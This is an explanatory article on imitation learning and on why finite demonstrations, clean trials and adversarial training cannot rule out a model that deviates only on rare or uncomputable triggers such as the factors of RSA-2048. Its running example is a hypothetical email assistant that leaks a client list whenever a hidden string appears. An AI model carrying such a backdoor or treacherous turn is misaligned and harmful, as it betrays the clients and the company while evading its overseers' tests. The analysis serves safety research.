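# Why demonstrations cannot tell a faithful imitator from one that deviates only on rare trigger inputs

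## Imitation learning and the claim that fitting human behaviour makes a model safe

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from records of someone else acting. The *demonstrator*, usually a person, provides the recorded behaviour, and the *imitator* is the program that learns to predict and reproduce it. Some researchers regard imitation as a comparatively safe route to capable AI because they expect a close copy of a person to do roughly what the person would do. But a copy can agree with every record and still behave differently from the person on an input that the records never contained.

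Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, pointed out that object recognition systems copy human labellers, translation systems copy translators and transcription systems copy transcribers, though few of the people who build these systems call the work imitation. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) describes language models the same way, because their training text can be read as a very large set of demonstrations of human behaviour. The demonstrator may also be a program. In *LM-GRASP* (2026), a search algorithm finds good orderings for a list of jobs, and a language model learns to build similar ones, one job at a time.

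### How training works

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning. Engineers collect pairs, each consisting of a context and the action the demonstrator took in it. For an email assistant, the context is an incoming message and the reply so far, and the action is the next word of the reply. A neural network, which is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, takes the context as input and returns a probability for every possible action. The training software adjusts each parameter slightly to make the recorded action more probable, and repeats this over a great many pairs.

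The quantity that training lowers is the loss:

L(θ) = −E[ log π(a | s; θ) ]

Here s is a context, a is the action the demonstrator took, θ stands for all the parameters, π(a | s; θ) is the probability that the network gives to that action, and E is the average over the recorded pairs. Suppose a client asks whether an order has shipped and the recorded reply begins with "Yes". If the network gives "Yes" a probability of 0.2, this pair adds 1.61, the negative natural logarithm of 0.2, to the sum being averaged. An update that raises the probability to 0.25 lowers that to 1.39. A probability of 0.001 would add 6.9, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply.

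That average covers only contexts in the records. The loss affects the network's behaviour in other contexts only indirectly, through how the network generalises. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the resulting policy (a rule for choosing actions) as close to the expert's behaviour only "as represented by the available demonstration data".

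### The argument for safety

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) presents an early version of the safety claim, that an agent should be aligned if it imitates aligned human behaviour well enough. The paper adds caveats, including that a useful imitator must maintain its quality in novel situations.

The most developed version of the claim, and the one tested here, is narrower. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced program trained to imitate people would very likely not take total control of humanity and then cause or allow human extinction. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans who did would accept extinction. A program that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very bad imitation in both respects, and easy to tell from a person. But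 an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well. Since training optimises the program for "indistinguishability from humans", which they consider a safe target, they argue that anyone who predicts catastrophe must explain in detail how so much optimisation toward that target goes wrong.

Cohen and Hutter strengthen this argument later in the paper. People have long objected to AI risk by asking how a system could be clever enough to take over the world but too stupid to understand what its makers wanted. Cohen and Hutter think this objection fails for reinforcement learners, which are programs trained to maximise a reward, because such a program may understand its makers perfectly well and still choose actions by the reward. The objection comes much closer to working for an imitator, because an imitator's capability comes from predicting what people do. A program that could outwit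 all of humanity should also be able to predict that people do not behave that way.

The safety claim covers only extinction, and a faithful copy of a fraudster would still commit fraud. The claim also covers only pure imitators. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learners that are penalised for straying from the probabilities of a purely predictive "base policy". The safety argument therefore applies directly to the base policy and only indirectly to the finished model. This distinction matters for regulation, since Cohen and Hutter recommend that regulators restrict long-term planning agents and spare imitators the heavier rules.

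The historical premise may prove less than it seems to. No demonstrator ever had the means to take over the world, so the records contain no examples of people declining to use them. An imitator might acquire such means. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives three reasons to expect this: the training data come from nearly all written text rather than one person, software tools add fast search that no human can match, and a program can run as many copies. The fact that no human has taken over the world therefore does not seem enough to show that a copy of a human would not. The objection is weaker against the claim about extinction, since most people would presumably not choose extinction even with unlimited power. It concerns what people would do in a strange position, so it would apply even to a perfect copy.

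### A copy that is perfect only where someone has looked

Another difficulty is that the copy may not be perfect. Suppose training yields a network containing an internal agent, a part of the computation that plans toward some aim of its own, and this agent makes the network output exactly what a person would do in every context in the records and every context that testers try. The network's loss is then as low as a genuine copy's, and it passes every comparison with human behaviour that anyone has made. The difference becomes visible only after the network has deviated, in a context where the agent acts on its own aim. Cohen and Hutter reply that training would tend to gradually remove such an agent, but this is a claim about what training produces and leaves open what a test could reveal.

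The phrase "easily distinguishable" in the opening argument obscures this gap. An imitator in the middle of seizing power is easy to distinguish from a person, but no recorded pair shows that moment. The loss therefore has no term for it, and training doesn't adjust the parameters to prevent it, however easy it would be to recognise afterwards. A commenter on Krueger (2019), *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, claimed more cautiously that the imitation is indistinguishable from the human "on this distribution", to a given class of judges with given information. The commenter thought that a judge would easily spot a crude takeover even in a new situation, but worried more about subtle ones and noted that extending the claim to new situations needs a separate argument.

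An internal agent is only one way to get such a model. Krueger worried that a network might learn how a person plans but get one detail wrong, for example by dropping the limit on how far ahead the person looks. The error might never show on short tasks. Somebody could also plant a deviation on purpose. It therefore helps to define the problem by behaviour rather than motive. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) similarly uses "treacherous turn" for any model that performs well in training and competently pursues unintended goals after deployment, whether or not it intends to deceive.

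### The faithful model and the deviating model

Suppose an assistant answers email for a sales representative at a software company and was trained on 10,000 of her past exchanges. A *faithful model* replies as she would to every possible message. A *deviating model* replies exactly as the faithful model does unless a message contains a particular string of sixteen characters, in which case it replies by attaching the company's client list. The string doesn't appear in the 10,000 exchanges, so both models give the same probability to every word she wrote, and their losses are identical.

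The string is the *trigger*, meaning an input, or a property of inputs, on which the deviating model behaves differently. Besides a password, a trigger could be a date after the end of training, a combination of topics that no client has yet raised, or, in theorists' preferred example, the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody is known to have factored. The *trigger probability*, p, is the chance that one input drawn from the training distribution contains the trigger.

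The *training distribution* is how often each input occurs in the demonstrations, and the *deployment distribution* is how often it occurs in use. They can differ because of outside changes, such as a new product line that changes what clients ask, or because the imitator's own replies change what comes next. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives the example of a sales representative's email, in which one clumsy reply alters the rest of a client relationship that cannot be restarted. The paper cites an older result by Ross and Bagnell for tasks that do restart. If an imitator errs at a rate ε per action in situations the demonstrator reaches, its error rate in the situations it reaches itself may be as high as T²ε, where T is the number of steps in the task. That sort of drift begins with small errors that are present in the training data, whereas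 a trigger can be absent from the data entirely and then appear in use because an outsider types it.

*Total variation distance* measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

Given a single draw that is equally likely to have come from P or Q, no test can identify the source with probability above 1/2 + TV/2, where TV is the total variation distance between them. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time are 0.1 apart, so the limit for one toss is 55%. For the two email models, a draw is one message from the training distribution together with the reply to it. The models can differ only if the message contains the trigger, which happens with probability p, so their message-and-reply pairs are at most p apart. If p is one in a million, one observation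 raises the chance of a correct guess above 1/2 by at most one in two million. Yet an assistant that handled a hundred million messages a day would meet the trigger about a hundred times a day, even if the deployment distribution matched the training distribution exactly.

*Prior weight* is the plausibility that a learning method gives a model before seeing any data. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda start from a finite or countable list of candidate policies and give them positive weights that add up to one. One option they mention is to halve a policy's weight for each extra bit in the program that computes it, so that simpler policies start with more weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the learner multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to the action, then rescales the weights to add up to one again. If two candidates gave the same probability to each of the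 demonstrator's actions, the ratio of their weights stays the same. An ordinary neural network has no such list, and the corresponding notion there is *inductive bias*, the tendency of a training method to prefer some models over others that fit the data equally well.

Finally, an examiner's chances of detecting the deviation depend on their access to the model. With *black-box access*, the examiner can only query the model, for instance by sending the assistant test messages and reading the replies. With *white-box access*, the examiner can also read the model's full weights and look for the part of the computation that checks for the trigger string.

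### Questions that the pair raises

People debating hidden deviations often conflate three questions: whether anyone can tell a faithful imitator from a deviating one, whether training would produce the deviating one, and whether someone can prevent the harm without telling the two apart.

Whether an examiner can tell the models apart depends on the examiner's data, access and computing power, not on where the deviating model came from. If the only evidence is the sales representative's 10,000 exchanges, and the trigger string is not among them, the evidence is the same for both models, however one of them acquired the trigger.

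Whether ordinary training would produce the deviating model depends on prior weight or inductive bias. Most of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's paper addresses this question. If they are right, training that nobody has tampered with produces the faithful model, so it may matter little in practice that no test can separate the two. That would not help a company that receives a finished model from a supplier it does not trust. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the paper, a commenter expressed the question as a ratio, the probability of treacherous models divided by the probability of the correct one, and thought the paper's approach would fail if the ratio was too high.

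The company may not need a successful test or a favourable ratio to prevent the harm. It could deny the assistant permission to attach files, which would stop this particular leak whichever model it had installed. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda propose a more general safeguard, an imitator that keeps several well-supported candidate models and asks the demonstrator to act when they disagree about what she would do. When a message contains the string, the faithful candidate predicts a polite reply and the deviating candidate predicts that she will send the client list. The imitator then passes the message to the sales representative to answer herself, so it does not need to work out which candidate is faithful.

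## What a finite set of demonstrations can and cannot rule out

A collection larger than the sales representative's 10,000 exchanges might separate the two email models, depending on the trigger probability p.

### How much n samples reveal

Suppose someone draws n messages independently from the training distribution and gets a reply to each, with all the replies coming from either the faithful model or the deviating one. Suppose also that the two models have the same distribution over replies when the trigger is absent, and never give the same reply when it is present. The calculation is the same if the demonstrator wrote the replies and the question is which model describes her.

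The total variation distance between two distributions equals one minus their overlap. To find the overlap, take each possible set of n message-and-reply pairs, note the smaller of the two probabilities that the models give it, and add these up. A set that contains the trigger adds nothing, because at least one of the models could not have produced it. A set without the trigger has the same probability under both models and adds that probability in full. The overlap is therefore the chance that all n messages lack the trigger, which is (1 − p)^n, and so

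TV(n samples) = 1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ np

The inequality holds because the chance that at least one of n messages contains the trigger is at most the sum of the n separate chances. If the two models sometimes gave the same reply to a trigger message, the overlap would be larger, so np would still be an upper limit.

With p at one in a million, 10,000 exchanges put the models about 0.01 apart, and the best possible test picks the right one 50.5% of the time. Two distributions are *statistically indistinguishable* when no test can tell them apart much better than chance, however much computing power it uses. The two models' samples meet this condition perfectly at p = 0, where the distance is zero for every n and no test does better than chance.

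### Two meanings of "no finite sample"

The claim that no finite sample separates the models can mean two things, depending on whether the trigger or the sample size comes first.

If a trigger appears in each demonstration with probability p > 0, the chance that n demonstrations all miss it is at most e^(−np), so about 3/p demonstrations will include it at least once with 95% probability. One occurrence is enough to detect the deviation, because the record shows the representative's polite reply and the deviating model gave that reply essentially no probability. This check compares the model's prediction with each record, so nobody needs to know the trigger in advance.

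The same arithmetic gives the statistical "rule of three": after n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. For 10,000 exchanges without a failure, this upper bound is 3 in 10,000.

For any number of demonstrations n, a trigger that appears in each one with probability p = 1/(100n) will be missing from the sample at least 99% of the time. With more demonstrations, a trigger must be rarer to go unseen this often, but for any finite n some possible triggers are rare enough. Only a trigger with p = 0, such as a date after the end of training, would stay out of the sample however large n became.

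Some triggers are so rare that a positive p makes no practical difference. If clients typed sixteen letters and digits at random, they would produce one particular string about once in 5 × 10^28 attempts. In principle, 3/p demonstrations would expose a trigger like that, but nobody could collect that many.

### A trigger that occurs once in a billion inputs

If the trigger appears in any given input with probability p = 10^−9, a million demonstrations have about a 0.1% chance of containing it, so an engineer who checked all of them would almost certainly find nothing. Over ten billion uses, the trigger would appear about ten times, and the chance of it appearing at least once is above 99.99%. The engineer would need about three billion demonstrations for a 95% chance of finding it.

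These quantities are plausible for a commercial language model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while companies' deployed models process billions a day. An evaluation with a thousand queries would have a one-in-a-million chance of including this trigger.

Even a sample that included a trigger input might not expose the deviation to someone who looked only at the average loss. Suppose that on trigger inputs the deviating model's loss is 20 nats higher than the faithful model's. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.) The deviating model then gives the recorded reply a probability about 500 million times lower than the faithful model does. But this happens on only one input in a billion, so it raises the mean loss by only 2 × 10^−8 nats. If the loss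 on a single demonstration has a standard deviation of 1 nat, the mean over a billion demonstrations has sampling noise of about 3 × 10^−5 nats, roughly 1,600 times the size of the effect. Shrinking the noise to the size of the effect would take 2.5 × 10^15 demonstrations, whereas an engineer who checked the records one by one would need three billion.

Someone who already had the faithful model could detect a deviation much better by subtracting its loss from the other model's on each record. The two losses are identical wherever the trigger is absent, so the noise would cancel. An engineer with only one trained model can't make this comparison. The engineer could instead inspect the records with the highest losses, but typing errors and unusual names can also cause very high losses, so in a billion records that list would probably be long.

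### What imitation-learning theory proves

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, use a very similar pair of policies to prove a limit on all imitation learning. In their example, a task lasts H steps and stays in the state where it begins, which is a rare state with small probability Δ and a common one otherwise. The two possible experts act identically in the common state, but in the rare state one always takes action a and the other always takes action b. The learner scores a point for each step in the rare state on which it matches the expert, and nothing in the common state.

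The learner's data look the same under both experts unless some task begins in the rare state. Foster and colleagues show that the square of the total variation distance between the two possible data sets is at most 14Δn, where n is the number of tasks the learner observes. They then set Δ = 1/(56n), which keeps the distance at or below 1/2. A learner that cannot tell which expert it is copying must do badly with at least one of them, and its expected shortfall there is at least

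(ΔH/4) × (1 − TV) ≥ ΔH/8 = H/(448n)

The constant is very conservative. By the exact formula above, a learner that only watches demonstrations has a less than 2% chance of seeing the rare state even once. Foster and colleagues use a looser bound because their theorem also covers learners that act in the task and ask the expert what to do at each step. Asking doesn't help here, because the learner cannot choose where a task begins. In a variant of the example, they add a state that the learner can choose to enter, where the expert's answer reveals which expert it is. A learner that goes there needs only a handful of tasks, while demonstrations never show the state because the expert never visits it. They call this example somewhat contrived, and it depends on the learner knowing where to go.

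The same paper proves a matching guarantee. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state and belongs to a finite list of candidate policies. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, behavioural cloning falls short of the expert's expected reward by at most

8R × ln(2 × number of candidates / δ) / n

where R is the largest total reward that one task can give. With two candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 5%, the shortfall is at most 0.35% of R.

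This is a strong result about average performance, but it does little to exclude a deviating model. If p is one in a million, the average loss from the deviation is at most a millionth of R, far below what the guarantee allows. Raising R to account for how bad a deviation might be also raises the allowed loss. If a leaked client list did as much harm as a million good replies did good, R would have to be about a million times the value of a reply, and the guarantee would allow an average loss worth 3,500 replies per message. The theorem also assumes that the network can represent the demonstrator exactly, which nobody can check when the demonstrator is a person.

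A set of demonstrations may miss many rare situations at once. *World Action Planner* (2026) adapts an older lower bound by Rajaraman and colleagues, whose proof spreads a small amount of probability over many "light" starting states instead of putting it all on one. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) uses a similar construction, in which each of many starting states has a hidden bit that determines the right action there. If a starting state never appears in the data, the learner has no information about its bit and can only guess.

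Together, such gaps can have a substantial probability. Suppose a tenth of the sales representative's messages are spread evenly over 1,000 unusual topics, so that each topic appears in one message in 10,000. After 10,000 exchanges, each topic has about a 37% chance of never having come up, so about 370 topics are missing, and about 3.7% of future messages will be about one of them. Adding a colleague's records would help only with topics the colleague had dealt with. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) uses this fact in a lower bound for learning from several experts, where one expert's demonstrations carry no information about states that only another expert visits.

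These proofs assume that the right action in one state gives no information about the right action in another, but people's behaviour is more regular than that. A representative who is polite about 630 unusual topics will very likely be polite about the other 370, and a network that generalises sensibly will predict this. But that prediction depends on the network's inductive bias as well as on the records.

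### Demonstrators who act at random

So far one trigger message has been enough to expose the deviating model, but it is not enough if the demonstrator's own behaviour varies. Suppose the sales representative unpredictably offers a discount in half of all renewal requests, and the deviating model offers one 60% of the time when the trigger is present. No single record contradicts either model, because a discount and a refusal are both quite likely under each.

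Telling a 50% rate from a 60% rate, with a 5% chance of error in each direction, takes about 265 trigger messages. Telling 50% from 51% takes about 27,000, roughly a hundred times as many, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the shift. Dividing by p gives the total number of messages, so for p = 10^−9 even the 10-point shift would need about 265 billion, compared with three billion for a deviation that always shows.

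Foster and colleagues prove a second lower bound for this case. At regular decision points, one possible expert chooses action a with probability 1/2 + Δ and the other with probability 1/2 − Δ. No rare state is involved, since every demonstration includes these decisions. But each decision provides evidence proportional to Δ², so the experts remain hard to tell apart if Δ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For any learning method, there is a case in which, with probability at least 1/8, the shortfall is at least a constant times σ/√n, where σ² limits how much the expert's random choices make the reward vary. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many demonstrations, but only twice as many for a predictable expert. The random case seems closer to language, since a person can word the same reply in many ways.

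In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) study whether practice can replace demonstrations for learners that may act in the environment as often as they like but receive no reward signal and cannot question the expert. To come within ε of a randomly acting expert's reward, these learners still need at least on the order of σ²/ε² demonstrations. For predictable experts, the results they collect put the number at about 1/ε. Ignoring constants, and with rewards scaled so that σ² is about 1, keeping the shortfall to 1% would take about 100 demonstrations of a predictable expert and 10,000 of a random one. In their analysis, practice teaches the learner how the environment responds, but only demonstrations show what the expert is trying to do. An email assistant could therefore learn from practice how clients react to a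 discount, but not when the representative would have offered one.

### What clean trials do guarantee

The data support a guarantee if the inputs a model receives in use are drawn independently from the same distribution as the training inputs. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, calculates this guarantee for a model that has behaved acceptably n times and will be used m more times.

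The model fails on any one input with unknown probability q. For the deviating email model, q is the trigger probability. Suppose that before any testing every value of q between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, which is called a uniform prior. We can model this by drawing q at random from that range, then drawing another random number from the same range for each trial. A trial counts as a failure if its number is below q, so each trial fails with probability q.

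All n + m trials are clean exactly when q is the smallest of n + m + 1 random numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so this has probability 1/(n + m + 1). By the same reasoning, the first n trials are clean with probability 1/(n + 1). Dividing gives the chance that the next m trials are clean, given that the first n were:

P(m more clean trials | n clean trials) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

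The chance of at least one failure in use is therefore

m/(n + m + 1)

After a million clean trials, the chance of a failure in the next thousand uses is about 0.1%. Over the next million uses it is about 50%, and over the next ten billion it is 99.99%. The guarantee is useful only while the number of future uses is much smaller than the number of clean trials.

Hubinger rightly calls the uniform prior conservative. Before testing, it gives the model an even chance of failing on its first input, which few engineers would believe of a trained network. After a million clean trials, the formula gives a 50% chance of failure over the next million uses, while the actual chance for a model with the one-in-a-billion trigger is 0.1%. The formula gives the chance that someone who knows only the test results should expect, so a person with good reason to think deviations are rare can do better by starting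 from a different prior.

The odds also improve if a single failure is tolerable. Hubinger estimates that if disaster requires d failures at any time during deployment, its chance is roughly ε^d, where ε is the small chance of at least one failure. With a million clean trials and 10,000 uses, ε is about 1%, and the chance of two failures is about 0.01%. If the d failures must be consecutive, the chance falls to roughly ε^d/m^(d−1), where m is the number of uses. These figures hold only if failures are independent. An outsider who had learned the email assistant's trigger string could send it twice in a row, and even one message would be enough to leak the client list.

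### Deviation without a trigger

A model could also deviate at random, with the same small probability on every input. Over n independent trials, an examiner cannot distinguish this from a trigger with p equal to the deviation rate, so the 3/n rule and the uniform-prior calculation still apply.

Hubinger considers a model whose deviation rate is as favourable as possible to one outcome: no deviation in n training steps and at least one in m deployment steps. If c is the chance of behaving acceptably on each step, the probability of that outcome is

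c^n × (1 − c^m)

Setting the derivative to zero gives c^m = n/(n + m), so the chance of at least one deviation in deployment is m/(n + m), almost the same as under the uniform prior. For 10,000 training steps and a million deployment steps, the best rate is about one deviation in 217,000 steps. A model with this rate has about a 95% chance of completing training without deviating, and then a 99% chance of deviating at least once in deployment. Clean trials alone therefore give little protection here, even if the model can't tell training from deployment.

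The calculation treats all deviations as equally harmful. Hubinger notes that a model might deviate more often on inputs that matter more. A test that counts failures would then understate the damage, even if training and deployment inputs had the same distribution.

Random deviation does leave evidence that a sharp trigger would not, because an examiner can send the same input many times. Jones and colleagues use this to forecast rare behaviour. For each query they estimate an "elicitation probability", the chance that one sampled reply shows the behaviour in question. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in use is

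1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting the behaviour, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them will, though hardly any would look dangerous when tested once.

Their forecasting method fits a curve to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small evaluation and extends it to a much larger number of queries. In tests where people might seek dangerous chemical or biological information, forecasts made from 900 queries for a deployment of 90,000 queries were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. This is evidence that some rare failures can be predicted from milder versions of the same failure.

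The email model's trigger string gives no such warning. The model is exactly as likely as the faithful model to attach the client list to any message without the string, and almost certain to attach it to any message with the string. If no evaluation message contained the string, both models would have the same ten highest scores and therefore the same forecast. Jones and colleagues say an evaluation set may be too small to capture the extreme tail, and they assume evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

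### Where the guarantee fails

The simplest failure is that deployment goes on too long. Under the uniform prior, an assistant with 10,000 clean trials and a million uses ahead of it has a 99% chance of failing at least once. Hubinger points out that continuing to train the model while it is in use doesn't solve this, because the calculation distinguishes training from deployment by whether a bad action can be undone. Retraining an assistant that has leaked a client list doesn't undo the leak. Continued training might still help by catching problems early, if it takes several bad actions to cause irreversible harm.

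The bound on how often the trigger appears can fail if deployment inputs differ from training inputs. If no input is more than C times as common in deployment as in training, the trigger is at most C times as common too, so the 95% upper bound after n clean exchanges rises from 3/n to 3C/n. With 10,000 clean exchanges and C = 10, the bound is 3 in 1,000. If some inputs occur in deployment but never in training, no finite C exists, and the clean exchanges place no limit on how often a trigger among those inputs appears.

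A trigger's probability in deployment can exceed its probability in training by at most the total variation distance between the two input distributions. Even a distance of 0.001 allows a trigger that never occurred in training to appear in one message in a thousand. A new product line could easily change clients' messages by more than that, and one outsider could change them by that much by sending the trigger string in a thousandth of all messages. Hubinger expects it to be difficult to make training and deployment inputs so similar that a model could find no difference between them.

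Some theorists recover a guarantee by letting the learner stop when it reaches an unfamiliar situation. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies imitators that must cope with arbitrary changes in how the environment behaves but may decline to continue. In this setting, a guarantee is possible but requires more demonstrations. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² labelled examples for predictable experts and at least 1/ε³ for random ones, even when the task has only one step. For an error of 1%, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 examples for predictable experts and at least a million for random ones.

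The imitator's own errors can also lead it into states that no demonstration covers. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that a robot with low imitation error can therefore still fail when it acts on its own.

Foster and colleagues give an example in which demonstrations never show what the expert would do in one of the states. On the first of two steps, the expert picks at random from a particular half of the N available actions. The actions in that half lead to a safe state, and the rest lead to a second state, where only one of two actions earns a reward. The expert knows which one but never enters that state, so no number of demonstrations reveals it. An imitator that learns only from demonstrations therefore has to learn which half of the first actions is safe. For the learners their proof covers, this takes a number of demonstrations proportional to N. An imitator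 that can act at random on the first step and then ask the expert for help reaches the second state about half the time, so the chance that it never gets there in ten attempts is about 0.1%.

They also prove a limit on how fast the problem grows. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, the chance that the imitator would choose differently at least once in a run is the same whether the expert or the imitator is in control. The two runs unfold alike until the first departure, so that departure must happen in a state the expert could have reached. An imitator that would depart from the expert in 1% of the expert's runs will therefore depart in 1% of its own, provided the environment is unchanged.

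The result does not cover what the imitator does after it departs from the demonstrations. The quadratic growth in Ross and Bagnell's older bound can also arise this way, because a task with T steps offers T chances to depart and up to T steps of harm after each departure. If the email assistant sends an out-of-character reply in 1% of client relationships, those relationships continue from a point that appears in no record. Such replies would be ten million times as frequent as the one-in-a-billion trigger in the same number of inputs. If a deviating model's trigger appears only after such a reply, it has p = 0 in training, but the model could still encounter it in one client relationship in a hundred.

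## Triggers that cannot appear in training, such as the factors of RSA-2048

An engineer can search for triggers directly through *adversarial training*, in which a second program, called the adversary, looks for inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably. The engineer then trains the model to behave well on those inputs. The adversary chooses its own inputs, so it could in principle find even a trigger with p = 0, which random demonstrations never contain. If it found every bad input, the trained model would behave acceptably on all of them.

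An adversary that could read the email assistant's weights might find the sixteen-character trigger string there and type it in. Christiano proposed a kind of trigger that nobody could find this way.

### Christiano's thought experiment

Christiano gives a "simple but silly" example of a model that contains a cryptographic puzzle, such as finding the factors of RSA-2048. The model behaves badly when its input contains a solution to the puzzle and behaves well the rest of the time. An adversary may understand exactly how the model works and still be unable to produce an input that makes it misbehave, because doing so would require solving the puzzle. Adversarial training therefore never corrects the model. If someone eventually solves the puzzle, the solution may reach the deployed model, which will then behave badly.

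For the email assistant, the trigger could be a message containing two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is RSA-2048. The assistant can check by multiplying, so its weights need to store only RSA-2048, which is public. An adversary that read the weights would learn what the trigger is but would still have no triggering message to test. As far as anyone knows, nobody else has such a message either, whereas the maker of a backdoor based on digital signatures has a key that can trigger it.

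### How close anyone is to factoring RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a number with 617 decimal digits, or 2,048 bits. RSA Laboratories published it for a factoring challenge and offered $200,000 for its two prime factors, but withdrew the prize when the challenge ended in 2007. In the challenge numbers that people have factored, the two primes are about equally long, so the factors of RSA-2048 probably have about 309 digits each.

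Multiplying two 309-digit numbers by the method taught in schools takes about 95,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer finishes in well under a millisecond. Recovering the two numbers from their product by trying every possible divisor could take around 2^1024 divisions. The best known method for ordinary computers, the general number field sieve, is much faster but still far too slow to be practical. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so a much faster method could exist.

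The largest challenge number factored so far is RSA-896, which has 896 bits. Stephen Weis factored it in September 2026, using software that he adapted with help from the AI model Claude. The computation ran for ten days on up to 2,048 graphics processors (GPUs) and took about 30 GPU-years. Earlier that month Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, had factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits. (Some names count decimal digits and others count bits, as Cook explains in *New RSA number factored*.) The previous record, RSA-250, had stood since 2020. Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on that record, estimated in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that RSA-260 would take roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250, although it is only 33 bits longer.

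Factoring RSA-2048 would take about 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896, as estimated from the leading term of the standard formula for the sieve's running time. That is about a trillion GPU-years, or a million GPUs running for a million years.

A large quantum computer could factor RSA-2048 much faster, using Shor's algorithm. The largest number anyone has reliably factored this way is 21, but estimates of the hardware needed have fallen quickly. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) puts the estimate at about a billion physical qubits in 2010 and a million in 2025. Physical qubits are the basic units of a quantum computer, and they are so error-prone that designs combine many of them into each reliable qubit.

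Several estimates from 2026 are lower still:

| Design | Physical qubits for RSA-2048 | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) | about 100,000 | nearly a month |
| *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) | about 102,000 | 97 days |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

These counts assume different kinds of hardware, so the smallest machine is not necessarily the easiest to build. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the Pinnacle design connects each qubit to ten others, and suggests that a larger machine with simpler connections may be more feasible. In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson found the Pinnacle estimate plausible but had no idea how much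 sooner it would bring a successful factorisation. He also persuaded the Pinnacle team to change their paper's original title, because he expected journalists to think the team had already broken RSA-2048.

Until somebody factors RSA-2048, its factors could get into the training data only by luck. There are about 2^1013 primes with 1,024 bits, and two of them are the factors, so a random guess among these primes would be correct with probability about 2^−1012. Even a data set with 10^30 different guesses, far more than any realistic data set would hold, would contain a correct one with probability below 10^−270.

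### Properties that are easier to check than to produce

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger extends Christiano's example to a large family of triggers. An adversary has difficulty whenever it is easier to check that an input has some property than to generate an input that has it. In Christiano's example, the property is that the input contains the factors of RSA-2048. It could also be that the input contains a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about how the primes are distributed. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, but mathematicians have looked for a proof of this conjecture since the nineteenth century without finding one.

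This difficulty depends on computing power, unlike the limits of random sampling. An adversary with unlimited computing power could factor RSA-2048 by trying every divisor.

The argument also depends on unproved mathematics. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which it can quickly check a proposed solution that shows the answer is yes. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. If they were the same, whenever a computer could quickly check for a trigger, it could also quickly find a reasonably short input containing one, at least in the theoretical sense of "quickly". Factoring might turn out to be easy even if the classes differ.

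### Who could produce a trigger, and whether deployment would contain it

Some triggers, like the sixteen-character string or an unusual combination of topics, are missing from the training data only by chance. Anyone who knew such a trigger could put it in a message, so the adversary only has to discover it. In deployment, it would appear about as often as the training distribution suggests, or as often as an outsider chose to send it.

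Other triggers are missing from training because they lie in the future. Hubinger gives the example of a model that behaves badly when the year is 2030. Web text contains many dates, so the date is a good clue to whether the model is still in training. If the model is still in use in 2030, the trigger is certain to appear. But the example fits his definition poorly, because a tester can type a 2030 date today.

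A model triggered by news from 2030 would be harder to test. A tester could invent an election result and a few headlines, but the model might respond only to thousands of pages that agreed with one another, which would be hard to fake. A good enough forgery would still trigger it, because the model would not have the real news in advance and could only check whether the pages looked real. Nobody can forge the factors of RSA-2048, because any two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to RSA-2048 are its factors.

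Nobody, including the adversary, can yet produce a trigger as hard to compute as the factors of RSA-2048. Such a trigger would appear in deployment only after somebody had solved the problem, but the solution might then spread quickly. Lu announced his result by posting one of the factors of RSA-260 on X, and Scientific American notes that anyone could confirm it with a single division. If someone published the factors of RSA-2048 in the same way, a language model that reads web pages would probably soon encounter them.

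It is hard to predict when this will happen. In 1999 Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, set a puzzle he designed to take about 35 years of continuous computation, but a programmer solved it in 2019.

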